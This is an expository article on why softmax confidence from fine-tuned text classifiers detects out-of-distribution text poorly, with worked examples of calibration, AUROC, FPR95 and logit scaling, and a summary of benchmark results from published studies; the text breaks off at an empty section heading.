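# Softmax confidence as a detector of out-of-distribution text: why it fails and what has been tried instead

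## What softmax confidence is and how it came to be used to flag unfamiliar text

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution behind a model's training data. In text classification, where a program gives each piece of text one label from a fixed list, the usual first attempt uses softmax confidence, the probability the classifier assigns to the label it chooses. If that probability falls below some threshold, the system treats the text as unfamiliar and does not act on the label. The check adds almost no computation because the classifier already calculates the probability. However, it is unreliable because it works well on some kinds of unfamiliar text but does little better than random guessing on others.

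Dialogue systems need to detect unfamiliar text because users ask for things the systems can't do. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) describes a personal finance system that maps each request to one of a fixed set of intents, the actions it can carry out. When a user asks for an account balance, the system picks the right intent. When the user then asks for something that no intent covers, the system picks one anyway and gives an unrelated reply. It gives its fallback message for unsupported requests only on the third request, which is also outside its range.

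Larson and colleagues built a dataset of 23,700 short queries from crowd workers. Of these, 22,500 fall under 150 intents and 1,200 fall under none. Queries in the two groups can be similar. For example, "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope, but "create a contact labeled mom" is not. A classifier that has only the 150 labels must assign one of them to the contact request.

That design assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) call this the closed-world assumption in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). An input can be OOD in two ways. In a semantic shift, the text belongs to a class absent from training, like the contact request. In a background shift, which Lang and colleagues call non-semantic, the topic,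 style or source changes but the old labels still apply, as when customers start asking for their balance in slang.

### How a classifier arrives at its confidence

Most of the classifiers discussed here start from a pretrained language model, a network already trained on a large body of unlabelled text. A standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the word pieces, hid most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task, such as bank queries with their intents.

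The network computes a representation of each text, which in the smaller version of BERT is a vector of 768 numbers. A final layer turns this vector into logits, which are raw scores, one per label. With 150 intents as labels, that layer has 115,200 weights, while the rest of the network has about 110 million parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts all of them together.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total, so that with K labels and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of label k is

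p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

Suppose an assistant has three labels, *balance*, *transfer* and *lost card*, and a request produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The softmax confidence is the largest of these, 0.665. Many papers call it the maximum softmax probability, or MSP.

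Softmax divides all the probability among the known labels, leaving none for "none of these", so even three equal logits would give a confidence of 0.333. Because the exponential grows fast, raising the first logit from 2 to 3 increases the confidence from 0.665 to 0.844.

Training usually measures how bad an output is with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For the request above, the loss is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41, if the customer was asking about a balance, and −ln 0.090, or about 2.41, if the customer had lost a card. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the labelled examples.

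### Calibration, error and unfamiliarity

People read at least three different things into a figure like 0.665, and much confusion in this field comes from running them together.

One is calibration, or whether a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The standard example, from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, is that 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct. Formally, the probability of being correct, given a confidence of p, should equal p for every p between 0 and 1. Calibration is a property of a whole population of predictions and depends on the distribution of inputs, so a classifier that is well calibrated on in-scope bank queries may not be on other kinds of queries.

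Error detection means judging whether a particular prediction is wrong, while OOD detection means judging whether a particular input is unfamiliar. The answers often differ. The classifier may get a familiar request wrong because it fits two intents equally well, or get a balance request right even though it is phrased in unfamiliar slang. The contact request is both unfamiliar and certain to be misclassified, since no available label is correct.

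In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that papers on OOD detection tend to state the aim of guarding against wrong predictions, but then test whether a score identifies inputs from a different dataset, regardless of whether the classifier labelled them correctly. They give the example of a classifier of apes and bears that sees a breed of ape absent from its training data. "Ape" is still the right answer, even if people disagree about whether the image is an outlier. When they compared how well methods detected wrong predictions across many kinds of shift in image data, plain softmax confidence performed best overall.

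The case for using softmax confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs is weaker, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Softmax confidence reflects how uncertain a classifier is about which known label to assign. A classifier of cats and dogs may be confident about an airplane if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. Conversely, photographs that contain several labelled objects produce low confidence even though they come from the training distribution. Li and colleagues still count softmax confidence among the most competitive detectors available, so their argument is more about the limits of what it can do than about how it compares with other detectors.

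Both kinds of detection need only a ranking in which wrong or unfamiliar cases score differently from the rest. The actual values of the scores don't matter. A model can rank cases well without being calibrated, and the reverse. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes a two-class model that is always right but miscalibrated because it always reports 0.8, and another model that is perfectly calibrated but useless because it always gives each of four equally common classes a probability of 0.25.

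Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found the same split between ranking and calibration in a question-answering model with 2 billion parameters. Their best score, from a small linear classifier fitted to the model's internal representation, ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 88% of the time, but its probabilities differed from the observed accuracy by 0.22 on average. When they prompted the model to state its certainty, the average gap fell to 0.07, but the ranking was close to random. A constant score equal to the overall share of correct answers would have had no calibration error, even though it cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

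Nearly all their test answers came from one dataset, so the exact figures may not hold for others. The separation between calibration and ranking follows from arithmetic, since squaring every probability in a list changes the calibration but not the order. For the same reason, as Alves and Vermeersch point out, an order-preserving correction can repair calibration after training but not a poor ranking.

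### AUROC and FPR95

To compare detectors, researchers first give every input an OOD score, with higher values meaning more unfamiliar. For softmax confidence, the score is the negative of the confidence. One minus the confidence gives the same order and is easier to read, so the ten invented scores below use that form.

| Inputs | OOD scores |
|---|---|
| Five in-distribution | 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.15, 0.40 |
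| Five OOD | 0.06, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution input. The five OOD and five in-distribution inputs here form 25 pairs. The OOD input at 0.06 scores higher than two of the in-distribution inputs, the one at 0.30 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. The OOD input has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%. Random guessing would give 50%, and a perfect ranking would give 100%.

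AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a working system has to use one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five in-distribution inputs, that means accepting all of them, so the threshold must accept every input scoring up to 0.40. Two of the five OOD inputs also fall below it, so FPR95 is 40%. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses at random would score about 95%.

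The same change can affect the two measures very differently. If the in-distribution input at 0.40 had scored 0.16 instead, AUROC would rise only from 84% to 88%, while FPR95 would fall from 40% to 20%. A few unusual in-distribution inputs can therefore make FPR95 much worse while AUROC stays fairly high. Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in practice, which matters a good deal when setting a threshold.

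Some papers use the name FPR95 for the reverse quantity, the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the toy list, catching all five OOD inputs means flagging every input that scores 0.06 or higher, including three of the five in-distribution inputs. With the same scores, FPR95 is 60% under this definition and 40% under the earlier one.

Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, traced both definitions through the literature and found that papers citing one another switch between them without saying so. Lang and colleagues count accepted OOD inputs, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count false alarms on in-distribution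 inputs, and for text they do so at 90% recall instead of 95%. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, also count false alarms, but use a clearer name, false alarm rate at 95% recall. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, defines its false positive rate the same way. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking which class each paper treats as positive. AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged.

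### The 2016 baseline

The detector goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They recorded the softmax confidence of ordinary image, text and speech classifiers on each test input, and measured how well it separated correct predictions from incorrect ones and in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones.

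Their text models were small, and none was a pretrained language model. They trained a linear sentiment classifier on averaged word vectors from 25,000 IMDB film reviews. For topic classification, they left some subjects out of training and used those as the OOD test. For part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, they trained a recurrent network on *Wall Street Journal* articles and scored individual words from tweets and blogs.

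| Training text | Unfamiliar text | AUROC (%) | Mean confidence on unfamiliar text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Customer reviews of products | 95 | 62 |
| IMDB film reviews | Snippets by professional film critics | 94 | 63 |
| 40 Reuters news subjects | 12 held-out subjects | 95 | 47 |
| 6 Reuters news subjects | 2 held-out subjects | 92 | 72 |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 held-out newsgroups | 75 | 65 |
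| Newswire (tagging) | Tweets | 80 | 81 |
| Newswire (tagging) | Weblogs | 61 | 93 |

The results varied widely. The best came from the sentiment classifier, whose confidence on product reviews averaged 62%, close to the 50% minimum for a two-class model. The worst came from the tagger, which averaged 93% confidence on weblog words even with 45 tags to choose from, and ranking by confidence was only a little better than chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed this to weblogs being closer in style to newswire than tweets are, and they marked the weblog examples as atypically close to the training data. Some of the tagger's confidence may be justified, since the same parts of speech appear in weblogs. But average confidence was still 65% on the held-out newsgroups, for which none of the 15 labels was right.

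How well confidence detects a model's wrong predictions is a poor guide to how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, as error-detection results from the same models show. The newswire tagger's confidence separated its right and wrong tags with an AUROC of 96%, but detected weblog words with an AUROC of 61%. The newsgroup classifier scored 89% on errors and 75% on unfamiliar text. The film-review model did better on unfamiliar text, scoring 82% on errors and 95% on product reviews.

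Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading when read directly as confidence but still useful for ranking inputs. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, even though the noise contained no digits. Yet the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher. They attributed the inflated values to the exponential in the softmax, since small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal. With text, too, detection depends on how confidence on unfamiliar inputs compares with confidence on familiar ones. In the table, average confidence was higher on the two held-out Reuters subjects than on the held-out newsgroups, yet detection was better on the Reuters subjects.

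They proposed the method as a baseline and outperformed it on some speech and image tasks by adding a network trained to recognise distorted inputs. Pretrained transformers such as BERT later proved better than older text models at detecting unfamiliar text, though Hendrycks and colleagues still found their detection far from perfect. Larson and colleagues criticised the tests for relying on held-out classes and text from other datasets, which supply a few coherent groups of text that differ substantially from the training data. In practice, people who misjudge what an assistant can do send it requests that look much like the ones it handles.

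## Why cross-entropy training leaves confidence high on unfamiliar text

Cross-entropy training does not teach a classifier to give low confidence to text unlike its training data. Every training example has one of the known labels, so training improves the classifier's ability to tell those labels apart. The loss does not depend on the classifier's output for text that fits none of them.

### Softmax only compares the known labels

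Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the logits (2, 1, 0) and (−8, −9, −10) both give a confidence of 0.665. A strange request might lower the logits for *balance*, *transfer* and *lost card* equally because it resembles none of them, but the confidence and the cross-entropy loss would both stay the same. Training therefore does nothing to make the overall level of the logits informative.

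A more accurate classifier would have the same problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label k given a text x is

p(k | x) = p(x | k) p(k) / p(x).

Here p(x | k) is the chance that a customer with intent k types exactly x, p(k) is the share of customers with that intent, and p(x) is how common the text is overall. Suppose *balance* and *transfer* are the only intents and are equally common. A routine request might have a probability of 10⁻⁶ under *balance* and 10⁻⁹ under *transfer*, so the probability that its intent is *balance* is 0.999. A bizarre request might have probabilities of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻²³, which also give *balance* a probability of 0.999, although this text is 10¹⁴ times rarer. Confidence can therefore be exactly right about the labels without indicating how unusual the text is.

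Li and colleagues point out that knowing p(x) is not enough to determine how likely x is to be OOD. That depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), which also involves how common x is among unfamiliar inputs. In their example, the inputs are single numbers instead of texts. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. The best model of the familiar data is centred on 0, so it scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual, even though the unfamiliar numbers are mostly positive. Using that model as a detector gives an AUROC of about 85.5%. Moving its centre further left makes it a worse description of the familiar data but raises the AUROC towards 92.1%.

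Li and colleagues also tested softmax confidence on text. They used BART, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on Multi-NLI, a dataset of passage pairs labeled by whether the first passage implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier was 96.3% accurate on familiar pairs. On SNLI, which has the same three labels but takes its text from image captions, FPR95 was 95.6%, about what random guessing would give. High confidence may be appropriate there, since the labels still apply and many of the answers may be right. The result on QNLI is more worrying because the task is different: each pair is a question and a sentence that may or may not answer it. The threshold still accepted 82.6% of these pairs as familiar (the FPR95).

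Training on more familiar data does not remove the problem. Bayesian methods average over many classifiers that fit the data about equally well, in the hope that these classifiers will disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulates, whether or not unfamiliar inputs exist. In a small experiment with images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, one such method got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grew, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary classifier.

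### Larger logits keep lowering the loss

Softmax confidence compares labels with one another, so it need not fall on strange text. Cross-entropy also pushes confidence up on all text, because once a classifier labels an example correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 reduces the loss without changing the label.

To see why, let y be the correct label and let m_j = z_y − z_j be the lead of its logit over that of another label j. After multiplying every logit by s, the loss is

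L(s) = −ln [exp(s·z_y) / Σ_j exp(s·z_j)] = ln [1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−s·m_j)].

If y already has the largest logit, every lead is positive, so each exponential on the right shrinks as s grows. The loss falls towards zero without reaching it, so no finite multiplier minimizes it. The table shows this for the request from the previous section.

| Multiplier | Logits | Confidence in *balance* | Loss if *balance* is right | Loss if *lost card* is right |
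|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| 2 | (4, 2, 0) | 0.867 | 0.14 | 4.14 |
| 3 | (6, 3, 0) | 0.950 | 0.05 | 6.05 |

Misclassified training examples can limit this growth, as the last column shows. If one in five requests with these logits were really about a lost card and the rest about a balance, the average loss would be lowest at a multiplier of about 1.06. Large networks, however, often label almost every training example correctly. With so few mistakes, larger logits keep lowering the average loss.

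The network cannot easily confine this growth to familiar inputs, because the same weights process every input. Doubling the weights and constants in the final layer, for example, doubles the logits of every text. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, measured the effect in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The average norm of the logits (the square root of the sum of their squares) kept growing during training, both on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that the network never trained on. They show one photograph from each dataset on which the finished classifier had a confidence of 1.0.

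This explains high confidence better than it explains poor detection, because detection depends only on how inputs rank by confidence. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number never changes that ranking when there are two labels, but it can swap some pairs of inputs when there are three or more. For example, the logits (1, 0, −10) give a confidence of 0.731 and (1.5, 0, 0) give 0.691, but multiplying both sets by 3 raises the confidences to 0.953 and 0.978, which reverses their order. Wei and colleagues' ordinary classifier still separated house numbers from familiar photographs fairly well, with an AUROC of 93.5%, although its FPR95 was 50.3%. Detection improved when they held the norm constant during training, a remedy discussed with other changes to the loss. This supports their diagnosis, but only for images.

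When logits are very large, rounding can also make it impossible to rank inputs by confidence. With three labels, if the top logit exceeds the other two by at least 18, a computer working in 32-bit precision stores the confidence as exactly 1, so all such inputs tie. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) tested the effect of this rounding in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* by shrinking the logits before computing an uncertainty score. The change made no difference for image classifiers they trained from scratch, and raised AUROC by 0.3 points on average for pretrained ones.

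### ReLU networks far from the training data

Some of the best-known evidence against softmax confidence is a theorem about inputs extremely far from the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from linear layers and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, the network computes a single linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a, where f(x) is the vector of logits and the matrix V and vector a depend only on the region.

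The theorem assumes that no region's V has two identical rows, and identical rows would be very unusual in a trained network. Under this assumption, for almost every input x, the confidence on αx tends to 1 as α goes to infinity.

The proof follows the points αx along a straight line from the origin through x as α increases. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter one it has left, and there are finitely many of them, so it must eventually stay in one. From that point on, the logit of label k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. Unless two labels tie for the largest value of v_k · x, which happens only for a negligible set of inputs, the top label's lead over every other label grows linearly with α. If the three values of v_k · x are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the constants a_k are zero, then α = 10, 20 and 30 give the logits in the table above.

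Hein and colleagues found that the distances need not be large. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 28.1 for house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two sets of small photographs. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range. When the researchers moved those values back into range, at least 98.7% of the images in each test still had confidence above 95%.

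Softmax can produce low confidence on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that each shrink as the input moves away from one training example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so each of the K labels receives a probability of about 1/K.

The theorem does not directly apply to a fine-tuned language model, because it requires unbounded inputs and text has no equivalent of multiplying by α. Hein and colleagues note that the same requirement excludes images from its direct scope. BERT splits a text into pieces from a vocabulary of about 30,000, looks up a fixed vector for each piece and accepts at most 512 pieces. Unusual text can change which vectors BERT looks up and in what order, but it cannot scale them up. Pearce and colleagues likewise doubt that magnified inputs matter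 much for images, text or audio, which all have a limited range.

A transformer is not piecewise linear either. Its attention layers multiply the representations of different words, and BERT uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and variance before applying a learned scale and shift. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation limits the logits, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1 as an input moves away from the training data. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, does not impose this limit because it rescales new inputs using statistics from the training data.

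Many language models have a further limit on the values that enter the classification layer. In BERT's released code, the vector for the first position passes through a layer ending in tanh, which keeps each of the 768 numbers between −1 and 1. The usual classification layers for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, also include tanh. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, has ReLU there instead, which has no upper limit, but its logits are still limited because layer normalisation comes earlier in the network.

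These limits are too loose to keep confidence low. A vector of 768 numbers between −1 and 1 can have a norm of up to √768, or 27.7. If the weight vectors of two labels differ by a vector of norm 1, one logit can exceed the other by up to 27.7, before adding any constants. With two labels, a difference of 7 already gives a confidence of 0.999. The architecture therefore rules out the theorem's limit at infinity but allows nearly the same confidence on ordinary-sized inputs. Confidence on an unfamiliar request depends on which representation the network computes for it.

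### When unfamiliar inputs have familiar representations

Pearce and colleagues analysed the final layer by splitting each logit into three factors. If h is the representation of an input and w_k is the vector of final-layer weights for label k, then, leaving out the added constant,

z_k = w_k · h = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k.

The norm ‖w_k‖ is the same for every input. The norm ‖h‖ scales all the logits by the same factor, so doubling it has the same effect as moving from the first row of the earlier table to the second. The cosine measures how closely the direction of the representation h matches that of label k's weight vector w_k. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

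A softmax confidence threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs flags an unfamiliar input only if its confidence is lower than theirs, which roughly means that its representation lies closer to a boundary between labels. With two labels, the flagged region is a strip on either side of the boundary. If 95% of familiar requests have a lead of at least 3, corresponding to a confidence of 0.953, then a request with a lead of 12 passes even if no training request had a lead above 8. Pearce and colleagues call this kind of failure extrapolation. A detector based on the density of the training representations could flag that request, because the request's representation only has to lie outside the training clusters.

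Ambiguous familiar inputs make the region smaller. They lie close to the boundary, so the threshold has to move towards it to keep accepting them. One example is the photographs with several labelled objects mentioned earlier, which come from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Li and colleagues found that the AUROC for separating them from photographs of new classes was only about 60%.

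#### Why softmax confidence often works

Softmax confidence performs much better than this explanation alone would predict. It scores between 75% and 99% AUROC on common image benchmarks, although models aren't trained to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Pearce and colleagues identify two tendencies of ordinary training that contribute to this performance.

Under simplifying assumptions, cross-entropy with a penalty on large values is provably lowest when the labels' final-layer weight vectors have equal norms and point as far apart as possible. With three labels, the vectors are 120 degrees apart. This arrangement also enlarges the region in which softmax can flag an input. Several trained image networks came fairly close to it, although related classes such as dog breeds tended to have more similar weights.

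To test whether the arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues trained several versions of a small network to recognise three kinds of handwritten digit, then measured how well each version's confidence detected pictures of clothing. They let one version learn its final-layer weights as usual and fixed those weights before training in the others.

| Final-layer weights | Accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy loss | AUROC (%) |
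|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 99.5 | 0.011 | 98.6 |
| Fixed, evenly spread | 99.6 | 0.014 | 98.9 |
| Fixed, "sandwich" | 99.5 | 0.360 | 71.6 |
| Fixed, "stack" | 99.3 | 0.276 | 69.5 |
| Fixed, "lopsided" | 99.2 | 0.079 | 73.6 |

All five versions were about equally accurate, but the three poor arrangements lost at least 25 points of AUROC. Accuracy on familiar inputs is therefore a weak indicator of how well a model detects unfamiliar ones. Cross-entropy loss was lower for the arrangements that detect well, which partly offsets its tendency to produce large logits.

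The other tendency is that a deep network filters its input for the features that separate the training classes. An unfamiliar input usually contains fewer of them, or has them in unusual combinations, which reduces both the norm of the representation and its largest cosine. In one set of examples, digits that the network knew had norms between 8.1 and 10.0 and largest cosines between 0.64 and 0.67. Four pictures of clothing had norms between 1.3 and 3.9 and cosines between 0.23 and 0.58. If the weights are evenly spread and have norm 1, and the other labels share equal cosines, Pearce and colleagues' approximation for confidence with K labels is

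confidence ≈ 1 / [1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖h‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ))],

where θ is the angle to the best-fitting label. With three labels, a norm of 8 and a cosine of 0.65 give a confidence of 0.9998. A norm of 2 and a cosine of 0.25 give 0.69.

The filter also worked on random inputs. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on black-and-white digits, 9 pixels by 9, and then gave it about 100 million random patterns of the same size. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable features of digits.

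#### When the filter fails

The filter can also remove the information needed to recognize an input as unfamiliar. Suppose the word "card" appears in a bank's training data only in requests about lost cards. The classifier can then label those requests correctly from that word alone, and cross-entropy training does little to preserve anything else about them. "Do you sell birthday cards?" may get the same representation as a report of a lost card. If so, neither confidence nor any other score computed from that representation can separate the two requests.

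Image classifiers can represent unfamiliar inputs much as they represent their training data. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on clothing and tested it on digits. One digit had a norm of 5.8 and a largest cosine of 0.56, both within the range of the clothing examples shown, and the network classified it with a confidence of 1.0. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The dogs' representations overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and a detector based on distance from the training classes had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

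Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much of the error comes from overlap and how much from extrapolation. They trained an image network on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. An uncertainty score computed from the softmax probabilities had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and a score based on the density of the training representations reached 92.6%. They attributed the 4.2-point difference to extrapolation and ambiguity between the training classes, and the 7.4 points between 92.6% and a perfect score to overlap.

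The split is an estimate, because any error in modelling the density counts as overlap. It also varies a lot between datasets. For the network trained on clothing, extrapolation accounted for a loss of 9.7 points and overlap for 1.5. For the network trained on photographs in 100 classes, extrapolation accounted for 2.0 points and overlap for 17.5. Overlap was the larger cause on average, but it was much the smaller one on two of the five datasets.

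Softmax confidence can detect unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly when the network is pretrained. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to classify satellite images, cancer scans, pets, flowers or bean plants, using the other four datasets as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax confidence averaged an AUROC of 99.0%, and the density score reached 100%. This is encouraging for language models, which are also pretrained, but a satellite image differs far more from a pet photo than one bank request does from another. Pearce and colleagues warn that confidence may do worse when the unfamiliar inputs don't come from unrelated datasets.

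Li and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the unfamiliar photographs came from new classes but otherwise resembled ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar representations using labelled examples of both, an advantage ordinary detectors don't have. Even with the largest pretrained model they tried, the classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 points below 100%. They treat that shortfall as error that no score based on the representation can avoid. A more flexible classifier might recover part of it, so the figure is an estimate rather than a strict limit.

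All of Pearce and colleagues' experiments and these overlap tests by Li and colleagues used images. The final layer of a text classifier does the same arithmetic, but the balance between overlap and extrapolation may differ.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

A different training loss or a better score might avoid some of these failures. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses the separate theoretical question of whether any method could succeed in general when it learns only from familiar examples. The paper defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets ever closer to the best achievable error as its training set grows, and does so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a given family.

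They proved that this is impossible in general if the same input can come from both sources. Suppose the one-word message "help" makes up 10% of in-scope requests and 30% of out-of-scope ones, and let α now stand for the share of incoming requests that are out of scope. Accepting the message causes errors on 0.3α of all requests, while rejecting it causes errors on 0.1(1 − α), so accepting causes fewer errors only when α is below 25%. We can estimate the 10% from the training data, but not the 30% or α, so no amount of training data determines the right choice.

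Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this second impossibility result for sets of detectors that have limited complexity and include detectors that accept infinitely many inputs. For fully connected networks, they found that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets that condition, but a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of ten pieces, so a guarantee about ever-larger training sets is of little practical use.

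These results concern detectors that must accept or reject each input. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks inputs, so removing the threshold does not avoid the problem. They conclude that different situations need different detection algorithms because no single one will work everywhere.

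The negative results cover worst cases, and detection may be easier on real data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirmed that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the algorithm can draw as many familiar examples as it needs and choose any detector. They also showed that stronger conditions make detection learnable. One is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance apart. A detector can then safely accept everything within that distance of a training example, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all familiar inputs. Another is that the inputs do not overlap and the probability density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar data varies smoothly. They suggest that practical methods may succeed because real datasets have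 properties like these.

Such a gap can exist between the texts but not between the classifier's representations of them. Two requests can be far apart in wording and meaning and still have the same representation if the classifier has learned to ignore what distinguishes them. A detector that uses only that representation cannot tell them apart.

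## Testing the confidence of fine-tuned language models on different kinds of unfamiliar text

In tests on fine-tuned language models, softmax confidence usually does fairly well at detecting text from a class missing from training. When only the topic or source has changed, it often does little better than chance, although in many of those cases the classifier still labels the text correctly.

### How to run the test

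The test needs a classifier fine-tuned on one dataset and some texts from that dataset that the classifier did not train on. Using the training texts would make detection look easier than it is, because networks tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on.

Researchers choose unfamiliar texts based on the kind of shift that matters for the application. To create a semantic shift, they usually leave some classes out of training and use texts from those classes as the unfamiliar set. To create a background shift, they use a second dataset with the same labels but a different source, such as restaurant reviews for a classifier trained on film reviews.

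The classifier then computes its confidence on both sets, and AUROC summarises how well that confidence separates them. Plotting the two distributions is also useful, because very different pairs of distributions can have the same AUROC. If half of the unfamiliar texts get lower confidence than every familiar text and the other half get higher confidence, the AUROC is 50%, but a threshold could still catch the lower half without any false alarms. The AUROC is also 50% when the two distributions are identical, and in that case no threshold does better than chance.

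If the old labels still apply to the unfamiliar texts, the test should also measure accuracy on them. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether high confidence was a mistake.

### Sentiment classifiers on text from other tasks

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2, a set of short excerpts from professional film reviews labelled positive or negative. They then tested the classifiers on unfamiliar text from five datasets built for other tasks: newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups), image captions (Multi30K), sentences from a translation benchmark (WMT16), and sentence pairs from RTE and SNLI, which test whether one sentence implies another. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence, in per cent, for five of their models.

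| Unfamiliar text | Bag of words | LSTM | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 17 | 44 | 83 | 87 | 90 |
| Multi30K | 77 | 55 | 93 | 91 | 89 |
| RTE | 63 | 36 | 89 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI | 56 | 53 | 92 | 90 | 92 |
| WMT16 | 58 | 58 | 85 | 85 | 83 |
| Average | 54.2 | 49.3 | 88.1 | 88.4 | 88.7 |

The bag-of-words model ignores word order, and the LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sequence of word vectors. Both were close to chance on average. On newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model scored 17%, so it was usually more confident about posts on topics like motorcycles and computer hardware than about film reviews. Reversing its score would have detected those posts fairly well, but nobody could know that without examples of them, and the reversed score would have done badly on image captions.

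The three pretrained models had an average AUROC of about 88%, but when the threshold was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts, BERT Base also flagged 33% of the film reviews on average, and RoBERTa flagged 43%. RoBERTa's false alarm rate ranged from 22% when the unfamiliar texts were newsgroup posts to 65% when they were the translation sentences. It is useful to check both measures because RoBERTa had a slightly better average AUROC than BERT Base but a worse false alarm rate.

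It is unclear why pretraining helps so much. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that accuracy explains it, since in image classification more accurate models are not reliably better detectors. The amount of pretraining text doesn't fully explain the models' robustness either. BERT was trained on roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the GloVe word vectors used in some of the weaker models were trained on about 840 billion.

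### Semantic and background features

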